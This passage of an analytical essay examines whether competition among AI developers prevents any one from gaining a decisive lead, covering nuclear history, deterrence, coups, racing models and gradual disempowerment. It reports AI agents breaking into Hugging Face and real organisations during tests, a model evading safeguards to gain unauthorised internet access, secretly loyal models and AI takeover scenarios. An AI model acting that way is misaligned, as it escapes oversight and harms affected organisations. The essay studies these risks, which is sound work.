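Open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, raise a similar problem. Stanford HAI found that the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight one grew from 0.5% in August 2024 to 3.3% in March 2026. The gap began widening in 2025, before AI had, by METR's account, become the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration.

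A gap has also had very little time to appear. If one company doubled its pace from 14 to 28 points a year and its rival did not, the gap would grow by only 3.5 points in three months. The uncertainty about a single model's score can be almost as large. The public data are therefore evidence against a large breakaway before the autumn of 2026, but one in its first months could easily go undetected.

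Anthropic's secrecy might help it keep an advantage. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had redacted METR's report partly because the details could give others "a roadmap". If he is right, rivals do not yet know everything Anthropic has learned about automating research, and they would speed up if they did.

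### What a growing advantage would look like

The table below gives the lead in both points and months, because a lead can grow in points without growing in months. The leader starts three months, or 3.5 points, ahead of its follower, with both gaining 14 points a year. The table shows the gap a year later in three cases.

| What happens | Gap in points | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Neither changes pace | 3.5 | 3 |
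| The leader doubles its pace at once, and the follower does so three months later | 7 | 3 |
| Only the leader doubles its pace | 17.5 | 7.5 |

In the second case, automation doubles the gap in points once, and the gap then stays constant. If both companies kept accelerating, the gap in points would continue to grow while the gap in months stayed at three. A growing gap in months, as in the third case, would show that the leader was improving faster than its follower could match.

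One good model could produce the same pattern for a while, so the gap would have to keep growing over several generations of models from the same company. The gap in months should be measured between the dates when developers finished their models, not their release dates.

More compute could also explain a growing lead. The total stock of AI chips has doubled about every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. A company that gets more than its share should improve faster even without automation. Cunningham and colleagues therefore want developers to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending among human researchers, experiments and AI systems that do research, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. If the company that automated most also improved its algorithms fastest, with no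 more staff or experimental compute than its rivals, automation would be the likely cause.

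## How large a lead would have to be to be decisive

A developer could stay ahead for years without gaining power over anyone. For the lead to be decisive, its model would have to do something that matters in a conflict or in controlling people, and the developer would have to use it on a large enough scale. Rivals and governments would also have to fail to catch up, defend themselves or strike back in time.

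A developer's lead in models can differ from its lead in what those models make possible. Let *L* be the leader's lead in months, *d* the months it needs to turn its model into a working force, and *r* the months its rival will need to do the same with an equally good model. The leader then has that force to itself for *L* + *r* − *d* months. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Use | Lead in models | Leader's time to deploy | Rival's time to deploy | Time the leader has the force to itself |
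|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 2 months | 0.5 months | 0.5 months | 2 months |
| Drone army, equal factories | 6 months | 24 months | 24 months | 6 months |
| Drone army, rival has better factories | 6 months | 24 months | 12 months | None: the rival is first by 6 months |

A two-month lead is long enough for a hacking campaign that takes a week, but even a six-month lead may be too short to win a war. The last row might describe the United States and China, since China manufactures far more than the United States. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also argues that AI is unlikely to let a country build weapons fast enough to dominate soon, because robotics is improving comparatively slowly.

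The same paper points out that AI good enough to defeat today's rivals might not defeat rivals whose AI is only slightly behind. A model that could break into any network in 2024 might fail against a network that a model three months older had already checked for flaws. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (2022) concludes that there may be no fixed level of ability at which an AI becomes dominant. Dominance depends on the size of the lead and whether it lasts long enough to take effect.

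Bostrom gives an example in which a six-month lead is decisive. The leading AI takes nine months to get from human level to the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, then three more to become far superior to people. When it finishes, a rival six months behind is still three months from reaching the first of those milestones. Bostrom thinks the leader could then disable the competing projects. But it would have to do so within months, using machines that already exist or that it can build quickly.

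Paul Christiano doubted that a small group could outcompete the rest of the world. In a reply to Bostrom that Katja Grace (2014) published in *Superintelligence 7*, he estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become about 10,000 times as productive to do so, which would match an economy of $10 trillion a year. Frontier developers are much larger now. One that spent $70 billion a year would need only a 140-fold gain to reach that level.

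A commenter objected that a project need not outproduce the world if it can overpower the major armies. Christiano answered that a government is more likely to seize a dominant company's assets than the company is to steal everyone else's. Grace adds that even an AI model more capable than all of humanity could give nobody a decisive advantage if many different people controlled its copies.

### Leads in earlier technologies

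The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Most Technologies Aren't Races* that nobody won the race for electricity, cars or computers in a way that changed the balance of power. Edison and Ford got rich, but every developed country now has electricity and cars. Nuclear weapons were different because a country without them had only ordinary bombs. Alexander thinks AI is more like the stealth bomber, because a country two years behind would have slightly worse AI rather than no AI. His exception is a takeoff so fast that a six-month lead becomes a lead of centuries overnight. He is sceptical of this because compute is often the limiting resource.

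Alexander accepts that a country can lose a war because its technology is slightly worse. In 1991 Iraq had tanks, aircraft and air defences, but most were older than those of the American-led coalition, which drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in six weeks. However, the coalition did not try to govern Iraq afterwards.

Bostrom looked at six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered important. He describes the lags as very approximate.

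| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 months |
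| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 60 months |

The dates depend on what counts as the same technology. The 36-month figure for the fusion bomb seems to be measured to a more advanced Soviet test in 1955, not to the 1953 test in the table. Half of these leads lasted three years or more, but none let one superpower control the other. The American lead over China in AI is seven to nine months, well within this range.

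Much longer leads have also failed to give their holders control. China kept the secret of making silk for more than two thousand years. The Romans paid a great deal for silk, but they did not need it to defend themselves.

The Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires are better evidence that a small group can take over a much larger society. Commenters on Grace's post disagreed about how much the conquests prove. A few hundred Spaniards won each time, but they had help from European diseases and from large numbers of local people who wanted to overthrow their rulers. Daniel Kokotajlo replied that an AI system could find allies too, perhaps by advising one side in a war. If so, it would need people who preferred its help to their present government, rather than an army of its own.

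### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from its first test on 16 July 1945 until the Soviet test on 29 August 1949, as Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* recounts. According to the business magazine Dialogue Review, Americans seriously discussed building up the arsenal, then threatening the Soviet Union with a first strike and carrying it out if necessary. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured a first strike. The government never launched one, and historians and AI researchers have offered several reasons.

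The US had very few bombs. Its government released official figures in 1993, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013* (2013). These figures differ from those of the NRDC, an American environmental group.

| Year | Official count (Department of Energy, 1993) | NRDC count |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 32 |
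| 1948 | 50 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 235 |

The bombs were also hard to use. They weighed more than five tons, and a trained crew needed almost a day to put one together, according to the military history site Weapons and Warfare. Slow bombers then had to carry them past Soviet fighters. In 1949 American planners concluded that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender and would make most of its people more willing to fight.

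Commenters on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggest another explanation, which is that Americans would not have accepted killing millions of people except in self-defence.

The government also misjudged how much time it had. A 1949 intelligence report put the most likely date of a Soviet bomb at mid-1953 and the earliest at 1950, according to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*. The Soviets tested one a few months later. Because the government expected its monopoly to last four more years, it had little reason to use it at once.

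The shortage of bombs is a good explanation for why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union in 1946 and 1947, but a poor one for 1950, when the United States had about 300 bombs by the official count and the Soviet Union had a handful at most. Restraint and doubts about what an attack could achieve probably mattered more by then.

These explanations have different implications for AI. If the problem was the number of bombs, a leader in AI would face a smaller obstacle. The United States needed three years to go from 2 bombs to 50, while a developer with enough chips can start thousands of copies of a model the day training ends. The difficulty of delivery matters less for hacking, which needs only a network connection, but just as much for drones and missiles.

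If restraint was the main reason the United States didn't use its nuclear monopoly to dominate other countries, that monopoly is weak evidence of what another leader would do. Few people would expect Hitler to have held back for four years in the same position. An AI system with its own goals might not hold back either.

The American nuclear monopoly may also have been too short. One LessWrong commenter thought the United States would have needed it to last about ten years. By 1955, according to the NRDC, the United States had about 3,000 warheads, including hydrogen bombs. That arsenal might well have been decisive against a country with no nuclear weapons.

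### Whether AI could overcome nuclear weapons

A country seeking to dominate the world would face opponents that can already destroy its cities. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman note in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that superintelligent AI would therefore have to make those opponents' threats of nuclear retaliation no longer credible. Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks it could, and in *The Free World Must Prevail* he compares the military advantage it would provide with that of nuclear weapons. He also writes, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if AI improves itself quickly.

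The political scientist James Fearon disagrees. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), he argues that AI will not provide a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons or a perfect defence against them. The attacker could not test its plan in real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, disconnect them from outside networks and find other ways to deliver them.

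A small chance of failure is enough to deter an attack on this scale. If an attack had a 99% chance of destroying each of 300 warheads, and each outcome was independent, three would survive on average and the chance of destroying all of them would be only 5%. But the outcomes might not be independent, because a flaw in the opponent's command system could disable every warhead at once. The case for a decisive AI lead therefore depends heavily on whether such flaws exist and whether the attacker can be sure of them.

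Nuclear weapons protect a country from invasion better than they protect it from other forms of pressure. Fearon worries more that AI will help small groups make biological weapons or turn a society against itself. Most countries have no nuclear weapons, and a lead far too small to dominate China or Russia could be large enough to dominate many of them, unless a nuclear power protected them.

Besides the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, Mateusz mentions North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have Stone Age technology and have violently resisted contact. But India could easily conquer the island and chooses to leave it alone, so the island's independence reflects what outsiders are willing to do and is little evidence of how large a technological lead they would need.

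### Claude Mythos Preview and a lead of weeks

Hacking is the clearest case so far of an AI lead with a direct use in conflict. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. By May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had succeeded at the same rate.

Ten attempts are too few to show that the models were equally good. A model that succeeds 3 times in 10 could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But judging by the public dates, Anthropic was the only developer with this ability for only weeks, though its actual lead may have been longer or shorter.

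Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Mythos, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar tools. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos.

This increase suggests that a few weeks of restricted access did some good, but it does not measure how much. The record month came after GPT-5.5 had caught up on the simulated attack, and some organisations may have used other models. But companies often repair a flaw before they disclose it, so some of June's disclosures probably came from work done in April and May. A disclosure also protects only the customers who install the repair. It can make attacks on everyone else easier, because hackers learn from it where to look.

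The effects of a lead can outlast the lead. A flaw that a company repaired in April stayed repaired after OpenAI caught up. In the same weeks, a developer that wanted to attack could have stolen secrets or hidden backdoors in important networks, and it would have kept them after its lead ended. When a lead is used in these ways, its length matters less than what the leader can do before it ends.

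Furman's exception for national security covers cybersecurity and military espionage, where "the second best just may not work", as Sweet quotes him. For example, a program might have 100 serious flaws, and the best model might find all of them while the second best finds 80. A company using the second-best model can repair those 80, but an attacker with the best model still has 20 ways in and may need only one.

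Furman's exception is most convincing for stealing secrets, where a single break-in can be enough. Controlling a country is much harder because its engineers can disconnect damaged systems and restore them from backups, and its armed forces can retaliate with weapons that do not depend on those systems. A hacking lead of a few weeks would be decisive only if the attacker could disable most of these defences at once and then take control before people repaired them.

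### How rival states might respond

A rival state does not have to match the leader's AI if it can stop the leader from finishing or using it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that states should deter one another in this way. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first covertly, such as by hacking, and if necessary by bombing its data centres. Knowing this, each state would have less reason to try.

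If the threat works, a country needs a much larger lead to dominate. It must get far enough ahead to both overpower its rivals and protect its own data centres before they act. Suppose a project needs six months of secret work to reach that point. Rivals that need one month to prepare an attack can stop it if they discover it after four months, but not if they discover it after five and a half.

Detection is therefore a serious weakness in the proposal. A missile launch is visible within minutes, but a data centre training a dangerous model looks much like one training a better chatbot. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that telling the two apart would require access to a rival's military and economic secrets. Sarah Kreps also argues there that long uncertainty about what rivals can do is dangerous because it leads to miscalculation. A state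 might bomb a harmless project or miss a dangerous one.

Delayed releases make it harder for rivals to detect new capabilities. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a mathematical model of developers that agree to slow down but can see each other's new capabilities only after a delay. In the model, a longer delay lets a developer build a larger lead before its rivals respond and gain more by breaking the agreement.

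Sabotage may also fail to stop a project for long. A developer can keep copies of its model in several places, so destroying one data centre would reduce its computing power but might not eliminate the model. An attack could still be worthwhile if the delay let rivals catch up. But bombing a nuclear-armed country could start the war that deterrence is meant to prevent, and its leaders may doubt that anyone would carry out the threat.

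Fear of a lead could cause an attack even if the lead would never have been decisive. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that governments act on what they believe a rival's AI can do. He suggests making an attack less attractive by protecting and hiding AI facilities, threatening retaliation, and offering rivals something, such as shared technology, in return for restraint. The threat of retaliation is weaker against covert sabotage because the victim may not know who did it.

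Bostrom expects governments to nationalise any project on their territory that they believe is close to a takeoff, if they notice in time. A company could then lose its lead to its own government while its country stayed just as far ahead of other countries.

### Power over one's own country

A government or company could also use AI to take over its own country. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI would remove one of the main obstacles to a coup, its leaders' need for many other people to cooperate. When Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in August 1991, for example, elite troops did not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. If AI systems did the jobs of soldiers and officials, those people could no longer stop a coup by refusing orders.

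The report describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could openly order AI systems that obey him personally, including military ones. Someone at a developer could secretly train a model to serve him, so that the army or civil service would install it without knowing whom it served. Or a small group could have sole access to AI that is much better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

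A lead over other AI developers matters for only one of these routes, sole access. If the courts, the legislature and the opposition could use AI of similar quality from another company, the plotters would lose much of their advantage. Open loyalty to a leader does not require the best model. A president could still use robot soldiers whose AI was two years out of date against unarmed citizens, and a better model from a rival company would not help those citizens much.

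A secret loyalty is more likely to succeed if many institutions use the same developer's models. Competition among suppliers would make it harder for one secret loyalty to reach a whole army only if the army bought from more than one of them. At present, these two routes are limited mainly by how little AI systems do without people. Armies still consist mostly of human soldiers, so a disloyal model could steal information or disrupt communications, but it could not yet hold a capital city.

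## Whether many competing developers make catastrophe less likely

Competition may keep anyone from dominating, but domination is only one way for AI to cause a catastrophe. A virus designed with the fifth-best model, for instance, could kill as many people as one designed with the best. Many commentators nevertheless infer that catastrophe is unlikely because no one will dominate. For example, when Srinivasan predicted a balance of power among AI systems, he contrasted it with "a single dominant AGI that will turn us all into paperclips", as Marginal Revolution quotes him. The paperclips come from a thought experiment about an AI that pursues a trivial goal with unlimited power.

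### How rivals could make AI safer

If one developer's AI got out of control, the others would have AI of similar quality to detect and fight it. Rivals also make it harder for one company to share control of AI with a government. Sacks thinks the most likely dystopia is one in which companies and the state combine their power to censor and control people. He thinks having several strong companies makes this less likely.

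Competition also spreads defensive tools. A bank can use a model about as good as a hacker's to search its software for flaws. And if five developers' models each run a fifth of a country's power stations, a flaw in one model leaves four-fifths of the stations working.

Customers and courts also punish failures. A company whose agents delete a customer's files may lose that customer to a rival, while a monopolist would probably keep the customer. The customer can sue in either case.

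These protections work best against failures that are visible, limited and reversible. A court cannot make a company pay more than it owns, and a pandemic could do far more damage than that. Defenders with good AI may be able to repair software in days, but they would still need months to test a vaccine and manufacture enough of it.

### A race to cut corners

Rivalry may also make each developer less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

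A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* is the enmity between teams. At 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose enmity is 1 and the two best teams know that their capabilities are 3 and 2.6. The second team can give up all precautions and score 2.6. To stay ahead, the leader has to keep its safety level just below 0.4, so it accepts a 60% chance of disaster. If the second team's capability were 1.6, the leader could take every precaution and still win. In the model, races are therefore most dangerous when the top two teams have similar capabilities.

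The next table applies the model's formulas with enmity at 1. The percentages illustrate how the model works and are not forecasts.

| What each team knows | Range of capabilities | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0 to 4 | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 0 to 4 | 8% | 33% |
| Every team's | 0 to 4 | 23% | 45% |
| No team's capability | 0 to 10 | 0% | 0% |
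| Only its own | 0 to 10 | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Every team's | 0 to 10 | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When all the teams know each other's capabilities, the danger rises because the top two are likely to be closer together. If capabilities range from 0 to 4, the average gap between the top two is 1.3 with two teams and 0.7 with five. When no team knows any team's capability, even its own, each of five teams has only a one-in-five chance of winning, so its own carelessness is less likely to harm it and it takes more risks.

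The exception is when teams know only their own capability and differ widely in it. Then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

In this model, teams are always safest when they know the least, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that doesn't know how close its rivals are has less reason to cut corners on safety. AI developers know roughly how good their rivals' released models are, and the models' scores are close, so the developers' situation resembles the most dangerous row in each half of the table. They know much less about one another's unreleased models.

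One objection is that the model includes a prize for coming first, which wouldn't exist if leads stay small and short. A developer that expects to regain first place within months has less reason to risk disaster to win now.

A later version of the model supports this objection. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck play a part. The chance that the better-performing of two states wins is

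1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *g*))

where *g* is its lead in performance and *m* measures how decisive such a lead is. With a lead of 0.5, the better state wins 62% of the time if *m* is 1 and 99% of the time if *m* is 10. Less decisive races are usually safer, because cutting corners does less to improve a state's chances. Knowing each other's capabilities also makes the states safer than knowing only their own, unless the race is very decisive.

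However, Emery-Xu and colleagues also model a race in which the loser, as well as the winner, can cause a disaster. Each state's precautions then protect it less, so both become less careful. With enmity at 1 and both capabilities unknown, the level of safety can fall by half when the loser's choices matter as much as the winner's. This version fits AI better, since a developer in third place can also lose control of its agents.

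The copying that keeps leads short could also increase the number of states willing to use a technology before they know how to make it safe. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that must make this decision. If the states are only moderately hostile, the one behind uses the technology only if it catches up.

### More developers, more chances of failure

Suppose each of five developers has an independent 2% chance (an invented figure) of causing a catastrophe over some period. The chance that none of them does is 0.98 to the fifth power, or 90.4%, so the chance that at least one does is 9.6%, almost five times the risk from a single developer.

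Rivals could offset this by containing one another's failures. If the other developers stopped four out of five failures from becoming catastrophes, the total risk would fall back to about 2%. Stopping that many would be hard, and harder for a biological virus than for a computer worm.

The calculation also assumes that adding developers doesn't change the risk from each one. A single developer serving the whole world might train as many models and run as many agents as the five do together, so splitting the work among them could add little risk. But five competitors probably train more frontier models in total than a monopolist would, because each has to build its own.

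### Systems that fail alike

Developers that train their models in similar ways may have similar failures, so the assumption that they fail independently is doubtful. If all five fail only because of one shared flaw, the chance that at least one fails drops from 9.6% to 2%. But the chance that all five fail at once rises from about three in a billion to 2%, and then no developer has a sound system to contain the others.

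A balance of power between AI systems depends on their having different flaws. But most frontier models are transformers, and distillation may pass a model's flaws to models trained on its outputs. Qian notes that Chinese-language text makes up only about 1.1% of web content, so even Chinese and American developers largely train on the same, mostly Western, internet.

But models may differ more in what they learn later. Qian cites an estimate that post-training, which shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training on text, took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024 and would take 55% by late 2026. Each company does this with its own tasks and safeguards. The tasks still have a lot in common because every developer wants agents that finish long jobs without giving up.

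In 2026, AI agents from rival companies failed in similar ways. During a test in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

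Hugging Face noticed the July attack first and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. This gives some support to the view that other organisations can catch what a developer misses. But Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI had been training models for months while they had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and it discovered this only after the attack.

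The incidents fell far short of catastrophe. They happened separately, and there is no sign that one company's agents worked with another's. They are evidence that rival developers make similar mistakes, but only weak evidence that their systems would all fail at the same time.

### Losing control without a winner

People could lose control over their future even if no AI system seized it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both depend on people's work. Wages have made up about 60% of American GDP for more than a century, and even dictators need soldiers and police. If AI did nearly all the work, companies and governments would have much less reason to care what people want.

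Competition pushes companies and governments to hand control to AI. A company that has people check every decision will lose business to one that lets AI decide immediately. Governments face the same pressure from other governments in defence and economic planning. Each may prefer that people stay in charge, but those that hand over less control than their rivals fall behind.

The loss could be hard to notice because people might be getting richer. Suppose an economy grows tenfold while wages fall from 60% to 10% of income. Workers would earn two-thirds more but lose most of their influence over what the economy produces. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In their more extreme scenario, AI outbids people for land and energy until some cannot afford to live.

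Voters could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. They compare this to countries where the government lives on oil revenue, needs little from its citizens and can more easily ignore them. The comparison is useful but not conclusive, because Norway has enormous oil wealth and is still a democracy, though it was one long before it found the oil.

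*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such gradual scenarios and points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stopped while companies still needed many workers, those workers would keep some bargaining power. A gradual process would also give voters years to respond while their votes still counted. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because companies that profit from AI would use their money to influence politics and public opinion.

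*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes one kind of catastrophe as an unintentional risk that arises from many agents together, without one responsible agent or one defining event. Adding competitors would not prevent this kind of catastrophe.

### Whether rivals can afford to slow down

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. A leader in the race model likewise takes full precautions only when it is far enough ahead.

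In September Dario Amodei called for developers to coordinate the pace of their progress. In a passage that Qian quotes, he wrote that American companies could slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects would pull ahead. A report summarised by Fudan University also concludes that a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without achieving its wider safety goals.

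Amodei's rivals were surprisingly quick to endorse a slower pace. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies did so within nine hours.

OpenAI also slowed down on its own. In September it paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models after one of them got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. The company said the pause hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, though rivals were still selling new models.

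On 30 November, nine months after dropping its pledge, Anthropic delayed training its next model from November to at least January. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. It has moved dozens of engineers, and is moving more than 100 other employees, to safety and security work, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

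These decisions are evidence that competition leaves developers some choice, but they have set developers back fairly little so far. At 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, less than the uncertainty in a single model's score. Anthropic is also continuing smaller-scale research, which will make up some of the lost time. No leading developer has yet paused for long enough to fall clearly behind.

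The pauses may even suit the companies. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer Chinese version of the same article, cites the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who argues that each better model costs far more than the last, so investors can see a clearer path to profit if the race slows. The 16% rise in Anthropic's shares on the day it announced the delay does not show that investors welcomed the pause, because a broker recommended the shares and the company joined an MSCI stock index on the same day.

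A longer slowdown would probably require legislation. Competitors that agree among themselves to slow down could be accused of running a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Amodei thinks only legislation can make every developer comply. Critics such as Sacks have accused Anthropic of seeking rules that protect it from competitors. Alex Tabarrok, the economist who writes Marginal Revolution with Cowen, replies that industries usually capture their regulators slowly and out of public view, whereas the debate about AI is public and most people are wary of the companies.

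Laws in one country do not bind rivals in another, and a country can fear a foreign rival more than the rival's lead justifies. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe how the Soviet Union exaggerated its missile programme in the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed it was far behind, and the United States hurried to build more missiles. By 1961 the United States had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four.

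Qian sees a similar anxiety about Chinese AI. People in Washington told her that the United States needed a bigger lead before it could slow down, but nobody could say how big. Without a target, "get ahead first" could remain an argument against regulation however large the lead became. The investor Marc Andreessen has already used the race to argue against AI safety regulation. In an essay quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, he called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI.

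### Which catastrophes depend on a winner

The expectation that competition will keep leads small is most relevant to catastrophes in which one company, state or AI system gains power over everyone else. If leads do stay small, a runaway system like the one Yudkowsky feared would face others almost as capable. A small group would also be less likely to have sole access to the best AI, which is one way a coup could happen.

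Whether one developer gains a decisive lead matters much less for catastrophes that don't require one. Amodei wrote that whether people can use a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards. With many developers, terrorists can look for the model with the weakest safeguards. If that model is open-weight, they can also try to remove those safeguards. Accidents, flaws shared by many models and the gradual loss of human influence don't depend on who is ahead either.

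Some economists who expect rivals to keep up still see risks in AI. Furman thinks that the risk of AI systems going rogue will be a shared problem, according to Sweet, although he said in a November 2024 interview that AI was "not something we should be afraid of" (listed by Harvard Kennedy School, 2024). Kenneth Rogoff observes in *Kenneth Rogoff warns that the quest for AI dominance is driving governments* that China has repeatedly closed American leads, but he worries that the race is making governments adopt AI faster than they can manage it.

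Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, of which 6 percentage points come from one party taking over. If the economists convince them that leads will stay short, they might cut those 6 points to 1. The other 4 points would remain, and might grow if rivalry makes developers less careful.
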